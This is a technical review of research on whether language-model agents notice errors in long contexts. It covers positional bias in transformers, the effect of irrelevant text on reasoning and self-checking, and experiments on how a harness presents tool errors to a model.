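Instruction following is a somewhat closer comparison, since a model has to apply a standing instruction without a question pointing to it. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave five open models requests with up to ten instructions, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, in shuffled order. The best model followed 88% of the instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten. Elder and colleagues checked whether the decline occurred because longer lists have more instructions in the middle, but found no consistent relationship across models between an instruction's position and whether the model followed it. They attribute part of the decline to instructions that are hard to satisfy together.

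This is evidence against a general penalty for information in the middle of a context, but the prompts were very short compared with those agents usually handle. An instruction also differs from an error in that the user has told the model to act on it. The warning about Priya's calendar is a remark at the end of a tool result, and the agent has to decide for itself whether it matters.

Models sometimes point out anomalies that nobody asked about. In another of Chroma's experiments, the model had to copy exactly a text of up to 10,000 words in which one word was repeated throughout except for a single different word, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". Claude Opus 4 sometimes began by remarking on the discrepancy, and in some cases it stopped to ask whether it should correct the odd word. This typically happened with texts of about 2,500 words or more, so models can notice anomalies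 unprompted even in a long input.

Copying is a favourable case, however, because the model has to go through every word and the odd one stands out against thousands of identical neighbours. Chroma also found that models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the start. This may be because a model that has to reproduce 9,000 identical words before the odd one can lose count, rather than because models notice early signals more easily. Chroma didn't report how often the models remarked on the odd word at each position, which is the figure that would be relevant to agents.

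Needle tests insert a sentence for the model to retrieve, so they can't represent quiet faults that consist of missing text, such as an item dropped from a list. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, which tests whether models recognise that a piece of text is missing, as another task on which performance declines as inputs grow.

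## Why transformers give unequal weight to different positions

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that builds a representation of each token, layer by layer, from the tokens before it. Some parts of this design favour the start of the context and others favour the end, even before training. Researchers disagree about how much of the U-shaped curve the design explains and how easily training can remove the curve.

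### Attention, the causal mask and the residual path

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention moves information between these vectors. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each one. Roughly, the query of token i describes what information would be useful at that point in the text, the key of token j describes what information token j carries, and the value is that information. When the model updates token i, it gives token j the weight

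Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ / √d), where r runs from 1 to i.

The score qᵢ · kⱼ / √d is high when the key of token j matches the query of token i (d is the number of entries in each). Exponentiating the scores makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1. Token i then receives the weighted average of the values.

The sum stops at i because of the causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy that token from its input. The model predicts the next token from the final vector of the last token, which is the only token that can draw on the whole context.

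Each layer adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector. This residual connection gives each token's own information a direct path through the network. Each layer also processes every vector separately, but most theories of position bias leave this step out because it moves no information between positions.

### A worked example with 1,000 tokens

Suppose a context has 1,000 tokens and every key matches every query equally well. Token i then gives a weight of 1/i to each of the first i tokens. In a one-layer network, the last token gives every token a weight of 1/1,000, so position makes no difference.

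In a second layer, the last token averages 1,000 vectors that are already mixtures. The vector of token k contains a share of 1/k from each of the first k tokens. Token j therefore reaches the last token through token k with weight 1/1,000 × 1/k, and this can happen only if k is at least j. Adding up the routes gives

W(j) = (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/1,000) / 1,000 = (H₁₀₀₀ − Hⱼ₋₁) / 1,000,

where Hₘ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, and H₀ is 0. For the first token, H₁₀₀₀ is 7.485, so the weight is about 0.0075. For the 500th, we subtract H₄₉₉, which is 6.791, and get about 0.0007. The last token gets only 0.000001. The first token does well because it is part of all 1,000 mixtures, while the last is part of only its own.

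Now suppose that each layer takes half of the new vector from the old one and half from attention. Over two layers there are four routes, each with a weight of 1/4. If both layers keep the old vector, all the weight stays on the last token. On the two routes where only one layer uses attention, every token gets 0.001. If both layers use attention, token j gets W(j). The first token's total is therefore (0 + 2 × 0.001 + 0.0075) / 4, or about 0.0024. The 500th token gets (0 + 0.002 + 0.0007) / 4, or about 0.0007, and the last gets (1 + 0.002 + 0.000001) / 4, or about 0.25.

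| Token | Two layers, attention only | Two layers with residual path |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.00749 | 0.00237 |
| 100th | 0.00231 | 0.00108 |
| 250th | 0.00139 | 0.00085 |
| 500th | 0.00069 | 0.00067 |
| 999th | 0.000002 | 0.00050 |
| 1,000th | 0.000001 | 0.25050 |

This is roughly a U-shape, but the right arm is only one token wide. The 999th token gets less weight than the 500th. In an agent's context the last token is usually a formatting marker, so even an error message that has just arrived would not get the extra weight.

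The left arm wouldn't add much weight to an old error either. The step-10 error in the earlier 40-step example is at 25% depth, which corresponds to the 250th token here, and that token gets only about a quarter more weight than the 500th. The tokens with a large advantage are at the very start, where an agent's context holds its instructions.

### Positional encodings and attention sinks

The attention formula does not depend on how far apart two tokens are, so most models add a positional encoding. ALiBi, one of the simplest, subtracts an amount m from the attention score for every token of distance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, used m = 0.8 in their experiments. At that setting, the penalty reduces the weight of a token ten places back, relative to the current token's weight, to about 1/3,000 of what it would otherwise be.

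Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which models such as Qwen use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Wu and colleagues prove that the slowest rotations make attention weights fall with distance, but much more gradually than ALiBi does. Their proof requires the total rotation across the context to stay within half a turn. At a typical 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the proof covers contexts of up to about 31,000 tokens, far fewer than a long agent run can produce.

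Stacking layers partly cancels the decay. Each layer gives less weight to more distant tokens, but those tokens have more routes through the layers to the current token. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues show that the combined weight at distance x peaks near x = t / (e^m − 1), where t is roughly the number of layers and m is the strength of the decay. With t = 24 and m = 0.01, the peak is about 2,400 tokens back. A stronger decay moves the peak closer to the end of the context, and more layers move it closer to the start. The formula has a single peak, so it doesn't produce a U-shaped curve by itself.

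The causal mask also affects models whose positional encoding is supposed to reflect only the distance between tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measures how strongly attention weights depend on a token's absolute position. Removing the causal mask from a model with a modified form of RoPE lowered this measure from 0.254 to 0.050 for the first five positions.

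Trained transformers also develop attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content. The sink is usually the first token. Wu and colleagues connect this to the mask, since every later token draws on the first one directly or through other tokens. Their theory also fits an odd earlier finding. When each token can attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the sink is still the first token of the whole text, not the first one within reach.

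Attention sinks seem to have a function. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks in small models that had learned to recall lists of 64 items. The advantage for early items disappeared, and in the GPT-2 models recall fell across the whole list. Performance hardly changed when the task was to recall only the last few items. Suppressing attention to the first token therefore may not free capacity for an error in the middle.

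### What favours recent text?

Wu and colleagues prove that in a causal network with only attention layers, the weight on the first token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Real models have dozens of layers and still rely heavily on recent text, so this account is incomplete.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) models a transformer with random weights. The worked example above is a small case of this model, without the residual path. Before training, queries and keys are unrelated, so attention is close to uniform. In the limit of a long context, H layers of attention alone give a token a fraction x of the way through the context a weight proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!. This weight rises steeply towards the start and, in a deep network, is tiny in the middle. The residual path adds a spike at the last token.

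Chowdhury tested the prediction on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens of text by measuring how much a small change to each input vector changed the output. The order of positions by measured effect almost exactly matched the order predicted by the formula (rank correlation 0.99). Removing RoPE made almost no difference, as expected, because rotating random vectors only produces other random vectors.

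The size of the spike depends on how much of each layer's output comes from attention. With the half-and-half mix of the worked example, the last token would have a weight of about 0.00000006 after 24 layers, less than a token in the middle, and the first token would get most of the weight. If only 5% of each layer's output came from attention, the last token would keep about 29% of the weight. Chowdhury treats the attention share as a parameter to fit.

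Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the share separately for every layer of ten trained models. They multiplied the layers together to predict how much each token influences the output, then compared the prediction with the measured influence. The error is the average distance that weight would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for a fixed half-and-half mix and 0.09 for the measured shares.

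The shares were calculated without using the influence measurements, so this large improvement doesn't come from fitting the curve. Most tests used only 256 tokens, though the method also did best at 2,048.

In this account, both the residual path and positional encodings favour recent text. Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, instead attribute the improved retrieval near the end of the context to the positional encoding. They prove that a simplified transformer with an ALiBi-style encoding has a U-shaped retrieval curve with a single lowest point if the network is shallow enough. When the encoding doesn't favour nearby tokens, their formula gives a curve that falls all the way to the end.

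Much of the apparent conflict with Chowdhury, who argues that the right arm doesn't need positional encodings, comes from a difference in how wide the arm is. Chowdhury's untrained network favours the last token itself, whereas Duerinckx and colleagues measure how well the last token recovers information from the tokens before it, so a one-token spike wouldn't show up in their curve. Chowdhury also reports that training spreads the spike over the final 10% to 15% of the text. The broad preference for recent text, the kind that could help with a recent error message, therefore seems to need a positional encoding, training or both.

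None of these mechanisms guarantees a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that satisfies their assumptions about causal attention, yet the middle token gets 84% of the weight. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, likewise conclude that neither the mask nor the residual path alone forces a U-shape. In their analysis, the residual path can preserve an existing preference for recent tokens, but they don't show that it creates one.

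### Can training remove the bias?

Chowdhury is the most pessimistic about whether ordinary training can remove the bias. In Qwen2, the most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times after. Chowdhury attributes this to the middle's small influence on the output, which also weakens the training signal that reaches it. If so, removing the bias would take training aimed at the middle, such as a higher penalty for errors on middle passages. Chowdhury doesn't test this or claim that the bias is permanent.

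Salvatore and colleagues see the bias as an adaptation to the task. Their models learned to favour recent items when the task was to recall the last one to seven items of a list. When the task was to recall the whole list in any order, the models recalled nearly everything but tended to begin with the first items. A recurrent network, which reads text in order, also showed this preference for early items, but T5, a transformer whose encoder can read in both directions, did not. On this view, different training data could remove the preference for recent text, but any model that reads from left to right would keep some preference for early text.

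Experiments by Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained small attention-only networks to find the label of one item among eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early positions, and this bias was stronger in networks with more layers. A U-shape appeared only when the training answers were always at the start or the end. With a positional encoding, the networks could also learn to favour the middle.

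Herasimchyk and colleagues don't model training, but their theory implies that changing the strength of attention relative to the residual path should shift the bias. They tested this in six models by multiplying the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2. The share of influence on the first and last tenths of the text moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although four shifts were small enough to be due to chance. The effects were modest. In one BLOOM model, weakening attention lowered the first tenth's share by 0.74 percentage points, while the theory predicted a drop of 1.21.

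The most direct test of whether training data causes position bias comes from search models. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned four versions of each of eight models to match questions with documents. The versions were trained on about 41,000 examples, with the relevant passage at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or spread evenly across positions. All eight models came to favour whichever position most often held the relevant passage in training.

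One of the models tested was GPT-2 Medium, in which Chowdhury had found the U-shape before training. After training on passages at the beginning, it scored 59% lower at its worst position than at its best. After balanced training, the gap was 8% and its average score was higher. Across the tests, balanced training reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%.

This is good evidence that a causal transformer's design doesn't determine its behaviour. It doesn't refute Chowdhury, because balanced data is a form of targeted training, and Yu and colleagues measured search results rather than the influence of each token. Their documents were also at most about 8,000 characters long. A search model only has to rank documents, whereas an agent has to decide what to do next.

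### From weight to behaviour

A trained model can override a structural preference by giving one token a high score. In the worked example with the residual path, suppose the 500th token's key matches the last token's query in the second layer with a score 7 points above the rest. Since e^7 is about 1,097, the 500th token's attention weight in that layer rises from 0.001 to 1,097 / (1,097 + 999), or about 0.52. Its total weight over both layers rises from 0.0007 to 0.13, which is more than 80 times the first token's.

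A good match can therefore outweigh position, which helps explain how recent models retrieve facts almost equally well from anywhere in a long context. The score a token needs for a given weight grows slowly with context length. To get half the weight in one layer, a token has to score 6.9 points above the others in a context of 1,000 tokens and 13.8 points above them in a context of a million. If it stays 7 points above the others while the context grows to 100,000 tokens, its weight falls to about 1%, wherever it is. This could produce the pattern in Chroma's needle tests, where accuracy fell with length but hardly varied with position.

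But the high score depends on the query. In a retrieval test, the question can produce a query that matches the answer. In the workshop example, no question produces a query that matches the incomplete calendar, so the old warning may not get a high score, and its influence would be closer to what the network's structure gives it. Position could then affect whether a model notices the error even if its retrieval curve is flat, although none of these papers tests this.

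None of the theories was derived for error messages. Chowdhury says the influence measure doesn't capture retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval failures for future work. Duerinckx and colleagues define a retrieval score, but in their model the part that depends on position shrinks roughly in proportion to prompt length. This effect can explain the shape of the curve in *Lost in the Middle*, but hardly the 20-point gaps.

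Position within a tool result might matter too. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents, the trained model was especially sensitive to tokens at the joins, and its sensitivity formed a smaller U-shape within each extract. An error line halfway through a long log might therefore have less influence than the same line at the top or bottom, even at nearly the same depth in the context.

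The theories also differ on which measure of position matters. In the earlier example, the error has 10,000 tokens before it and 30,000 after it, and an irrelevant 100,000-token log is added. In the two-layer example with the residual path, the error's weight falls by about 61% if the log comes after it and by about 81% if before. With a strong distance decay like ALiBi's, a log before the error would change almost nothing, because the error stays the same distance from the end of the context, while a log after it would remove nearly all of the error's remaining weight.

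## How added context changes checking and task performance

Retrieval tests measure whether a model can find an error when it looks for one, but not whether it will look. Experiments that add irrelevant text to a model's context give some evidence about checking. With the extra text, models reason for less time about the same problem and double-check their answers less often. They also tend to solve fewer problems, even when they can recite all the information they need.

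### The same problems with irrelevant text added

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems under four conditions. The baseline presented one problem on its own. The "subtask" condition put two independent problems in one message. The "long input" condition put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before the problem. The "multi-turn" condition presented the problem second in a conversation, after an unrelated one.

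The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad-level maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions. The baseline column below gives accuracy in percent, then the average number of reasoning tokens the model wrote before answering. The other columns give the change from the baseline, first in accuracy (in percentage points) and then in reasoning length. For the subtask condition, reasoning length is measured per problem.

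| Test and model | Baseline | Subtask | Long input | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO: Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 / 28,771 | −12.1 / −30% | −6.7 / −43% | −7.5 / −40% |
| IMO: Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 / 9,240 | −19.9 / −39% | −5.7 / −32% | −1.7 / −19% |
| IMO: gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 / 24,180 | −9.8 / −28% | −9.8 / −51% | −4.5 / −18% |
| IMO: Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 / 23,090 | −15.8 / −41% | −2.5 / −14% | −0.3 / −6% |
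| IMO: Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 / 29,615 | −9.8 / −34% | −4.0 / −21% | −2.0 / +3% |
| GPQA: Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 / 12,364 | −1.5 / −41% | −3.0 / −44% | −1.3 / −62% |
| GPQA: Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 / 3,638 | −4.3 / −39% | −1.5 / −44% | −5.6 / −63% |
| GPQA: gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 / 10,762 | −14.3 / −31% | −20.7 / −66% | −5.8 / −58% |
| GPQA: Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 / 12,927 | −0.2 / −39% | 0.0 / −16% | −0.9 / −74% |
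| GPQA: Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 / 11,121 | −10.9 / −31% | −3.6 / −31% | −8.4 / −58% |

Reasoning got shorter in 29 of the 30 comparisons with the baseline, and accuracy never rose. The largest cut was 74%, by Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA in the multi-turn condition, but its accuracy fell by less than a point, so some of the reasoning that models drop is evidently redundant. When Shakespeare came first, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning on GPQA by 66% and lost 20.7 points of accuracy. In repeated runs of 30 olympiad problems, most of the accuracy loss was on the medium and hard ones.

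On MATH-500, an easier set of maths problems, even a few hundred irrelevant tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by about half. Mathematical lemmas had much the same effect as Shakespeare on the two models that Rodionov and colleagues tested with them, so the added text doesn't have to be off-topic.

### Why the reasoning stops sooner

The added plays didn't seem to confuse the models. When Qwen3-32B mentioned them at all, it called them irrelevant and went back to the maths. It reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens, down from 797. Most of the reduction came in the reasoning after that answer, where a model would normally double-check it. That part shrank by 36%, from 2,624 tokens to 1,677.

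The reasoning written after the Shakespeare text may have left less to check. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B generate 64 new tokens in their place, with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem. The table shows how often the new text ended the reasoning or contained a word typical of second thoughts.

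| Inserted text | Reasoning ended | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

The reasoning up to the cut was identical in every row, so the inserted text must have caused the difference. That text came before the problem, so the candidate answer stayed at the end of the context, right before the model either checked it or stopped. This is the paper's most useful result on error position, because the model checked less even though the answer was recent.

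The model also became more confident in the same unfinished work. For traces written without any extra text, it gave its highest confidence rating 62.0% of the time when the problem appeared alone and 90.4% of the time after 16,000 irrelevant tokens. When the model rated its confidence with a number instead of a phrase, the rise was smaller, from 85.9% to 90.4%.

The resampling result doesn't hold equally for every model. When Gemma 4 31B continued reasoning traces it had written with Shakespeare's plays earlier in the context, it ended its reasoning 16.1% of the time, whether or not the plays were removed. An earlier conversation turn roughly doubled that rate, to 32.9%. For Gemma, context length may therefore matter less than the presence of work it has already finished, and an agent's record contains a lot of finished work.

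### What an extra check restored

If models lose accuracy only because they stop too soon, making them continue should restore it. Rodionov and colleagues tested this on reasoning the model had written for olympiad problems with Shakespeare's plays earlier in its context. They added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the reasoning and had the model continue, either with the plays still in the context or without them.

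| Model | After Shakespeare | Extra check, plays kept | Extra check, plays removed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

With the plays kept in context, the check recovered 23% of Gemma's lost accuracy and 10% of Qwen's. Removing the plays raised this to 84% for Gemma but only 22% for Qwen. One point is only four problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that irrelevant text makes models less likely to check and makes their checks less effective, and that a late check can't always fix earlier reasoning errors.

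When Shakespeare's plays came before the problem, an instruction to reason with maximum effort raised accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.9 for Gemma. It lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning was still 51% shorter than without the plays. Training restored the length of reasoning better than its accuracy. Models easily learn to write words like "wait," but they may not check their work usefully when they do. Olmo 3 7B, a small model, trained on examples with irrelevant text and learned to reason almost as long after 32,000 tokens of it as without it. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% after Shakespeare and to 89.8% after a long conversation.

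### Harm from length when retrieval is perfect

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested separately whether models could find information and whether they could use it. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, as many as without the essays, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

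The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. They then moved the blank space to the front, so that the evidence came directly before the question at every length. With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B.

In another test, Du and colleagues blocked the two models from attending to the filler. Llama's score on a coding test fell 50 points from a baseline of 57.3%. This is better evidence about the effect of distance than of length, though Du and colleagues count it as harm from length. The models could attend only to the evidence and the question, so the filler couldn't dilute their attention, and only the distance between the evidence and the question changed.

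The large drops came from the two smallest models, and the larger models did better. With 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o still added up variables perfectly but lost 7.0 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the same maths problems. The paper's figures for Claude are hard to trust because they are identical for two different tasks. All of these models are now old.

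In the earlier account of noticing, an agent has to look for a problem and then find it. These results add a third step, which is drawing the right conclusion from what it finds. For example, an agent may be able to quote "sync incomplete" from a calendar result and still treat an empty day as free.

### Agents with long irrelevant histories

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, split each of 56 tasks on live websites into two parts, with the second depending on the first. An agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length of 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. Without these records, the agents succeeded in 40% to 50% of cases. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini's success rate was 21.2% and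 GPT-4.1's was 2.7%.

The insertions lengthened the context and also meant that the agent started on the website of the last unrelated task, so it had to realise that it was in the wrong place and work out where to go. GPT-4.1 got back to the right site in 28% of runs and completed the task in only a quarter of those, while o4-mini got back in 59% and completed a little over a third of those. Even after finding the right site, an agent could forget other details, such as the route of a cruise.

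Many of the failed agents had clear evidence of their errors in the context. Some repeated the same useless action until they ran out of steps, although their instructions told them how to break out of a loop. Others searched the wrong website without realising it. The evidence was usually recent, since each failed click was near the end of the context. But Chung and colleagues saw no clear trend in the types of failure as the context grew, so the added length may not be why the agents missed their errors.

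Zeng, Huang and He (2026) also found agents stopping too early in *LOCA-bench*, which kept the instructions of 15 office-type tasks fixed and increased the data the agent had to read. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of data and 14.7% with 256,000. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. One agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and concluded that none existed. This looks like the early stopping in *Reasoning Shift*, but more data also means more work, and the largest environments didn't fit in Claude's context window.

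The form of the added text matters too. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about recorded logs of a guessing game. In the "concise" logs, the tool returned short answers, so it took hundreds of turns to fill the context. The "verbose" logs had fewer turns, each with long lists of candidates. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy at 128,000 tokens and how much text it had to go through to gather the evidence for an answer.

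| Log format | Question about | Text to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | The game's feedback | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Concise | The game's feedback | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranged from 25.3% to 68.2% at the same total length. Dense tool output made answers inside it harder to extract, but did little harm when the answer was elsewhere. An error line inside a huge log may also be harder to use than the same line in a short result, but this is an extrapolation because the logs contained no faults and each question told the model what to look for.

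In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random tokens after the descriptions of ordinary tool-use tasks with detailed instructions. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from about 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, with most of the drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points. Padding placed after the task increases both the length of the context and the distance back to the instructions, so these figures don't separate the two effects. The paper compares padding before and after the task, and different kinds of padding, only on harmful requests. A model can score low on those by refusing, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary work.

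### A counter that follows its own mistakes

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, on a task of 400 very easy steps. At each step the model received a record and wrote one line containing the number of records so far, the record's code, the sum of two integers and a copied token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum.

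In 20 runs without extra text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When an irrelevant block of text came before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the codes and sums were about as accurate as before. Total length is unlikely to explain this, because the harness removed each block before the next step, so the prompt at step 100 was only about 800 tokens longer than usual. The block also separated the new record from the model's previous count, and Serval suggests it may have disrupted the layout the model was following.

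Spotting duplicates resembles noticing a quiet fault, because the model has to compare a new result with an old one. In the runs without extra text, the model didn't get worse at spotting codes repeated from 5 or 40 steps back as the history grew. It missed 7 of 120 in the first 200 steps and 4 of 100 after that. It missed codes from further back more often, but the miss rate didn't rise steadily with distance (20 of 80 from 150 steps back and 8 of 80 from 300). The clearest change was in false alarms, which rose from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second, out of nearly 4,000 new codes in each half. A longer history may therefore make an agent report problems that don't exist, as well as miss real ones.

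In a separate test, Serval planted an error by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers, around step 100. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number, although the line just before it gave the correct one. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the true count, typically within one step. The model had little chance to flag the error, because the task told it to continue the count and its answers had a fixed format. This test had no irrelevant blocks, so it shows that a model can continue from a recent error even without added text.

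### More text or more steps?

Longer agent runs contain both more text and more chances to fail. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that the number of steps is what matters. In tests of nine models, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the harness shortened the history than when it kept all of it. But shortening the history also removed the models' own earlier work, which they may have needed. The "padded" condition put all the operations into a single prompt and added no filler. The experiment is good evidence against careless truncation, but it doesn't show that irrelevant text is harmless.

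Two other papers give stronger evidence that length alone doesn't explain poor performance. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents did worse on tasks that needed more dependent repairs, even when their prompts were of similar size. Within a single task, runs with longer prompts scored slightly better, if anything. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on many items at once and found that adding irrelevant text to each item did not substantially affect success. Added length probably does the most harm on tasks where models can make mistakes that only rechecking would catch.

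### What this means for an error that has just arrived

None of these experiments measured whether a model notices a planted error as irrelevant text is added around it. Serval's test had a planted error but no added text. The web agents and the agents in *LOCA-bench* made mistakes that they could have noticed, but neither study separately scored whether they did. In *Reasoning Shift*, the experiments by Du and colleagues, and the ordinary tasks that Hadeliya and colleagues padded, the only errors were the models' own.

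Even so, there is good reason to expect that an agent is less likely to notice a recent error when its context is long. Suppose the agent scheduling the workshop reads Priya's incomplete calendar at step 40, just before it picks a day, and its record already holds 100,000 tokens of unrelated logs. The warning is at the end of the context, where it's easy to find, but the agent sees an empty day and settles on 20 May. It might have reread the last line of the calendar if its record were short, but the long record makes it more likely to book the room straight away.

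Adding text after an error moves the error further back but also lengthens the context, and the extra length alone could suppress checking. A log placed before the error adds length without changing the error's distance from the end, so it may not be a neutral control. Suppose an agent notices an error 60% of the time with no log, 45% with a log before the error and 35% with the same log after it. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the whole 25-point drop to distance, when 15 points would come from the longer context and 10 from moving the error further back.

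## Which message carries the error: tool result, user turn or the agent's own reasoning

An agent can act differently on the same error at the end of the context depending on the type of message that contains it. Errors usually arrive in tool results, but a harness can also repeat them in a user message, and an agent's own mistakes often begin in its reasoning. Moving an error to another type of message usually changes its position in the context too, so it's easy to mistake an effect of message type for an effect of position.

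### Roles, error flags and recovery notes

Each message in an agent's record has a role: system (standing instructions), user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. Before the model reads the record, a chat template (a set of formatting rules) joins the messages into one stream of tokens, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it has. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that models judge who sent a message by its content and formatting as well as by the markers, even though the markers alone would be enough.

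A harness can flag a tool result as failed (`is_error` in Anthropic's interface, `isError` in the Model Context Protocol). Some harnesses also add a note telling the agent how to recover. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent that sorts tool errors into six types, such as a missing file or a rate limit, and puts a matching note immediately before the model's next turn. Specific advice, such as telling the model to read the file again, worked much better than a general request to try again. The harness gives up after three failed attempts at the same error, because earlier versions repeated some reminders on every turn and the agent got stuck responding to them.

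Several agent frameworks have similar features. Woo and colleagues surveyed them in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any, so they ran their own experiments on how to deliver an error.

### One failed call in five forms

Woo and colleagues classify errors by what the agent should do next. It should repeat the call after a transient error, correct the call after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. An ambiguous error, such as a missing file, has no single correct response.

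The researchers wrote one sentence of guidance for each kind of error except ambiguous ones, and compared five ways of presenting a failure, called C0 to C4. The table shows what the model would read at the decision step if a user asked about the weather while the weather service was briefly unavailable.

| Form | User's request | Failed call and its result | New user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | "What's the weather in San Francisco?" | The call to get_weather, then "HTTP 503: Service Unavailable" | None |
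| C1 | As in C0 | As in C0, plus "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." | None |
| C2 | As in C0, plus "Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called get_weather with location=San Francisco and it failed with: HTTP 503: Service Unavailable", then the guidance from C1 | Absent | None |
| C3 | As in C0 | As in C0 | The note and guidance from C2 |
| C4 | As in C0 | Absent | The note and guidance from C2 |

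C0 is what the harness would normally send. In C2, C3 and C4, the software writes the note, but it appears to the model in a user message.

### Giving up or calling again

The first study tested six open models on 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as a flight-status lookup. Woo and colleagues later added two larger models. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of cases in which the model correctly repeated the call after a transient error. The second is the percentage in which it correctly stopped after an unrecoverable one. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

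| Model | C0 | C1 | Note without guidance | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 / 100 | 43 / 100 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 / 100 | 8 / 100 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 / 2 | 98 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 / 100 | 23 / 100 | 95 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
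| Qwen2.5-32B (added) | 42 / 100 | 78 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-32B (added) | 32 / 100 | 55 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

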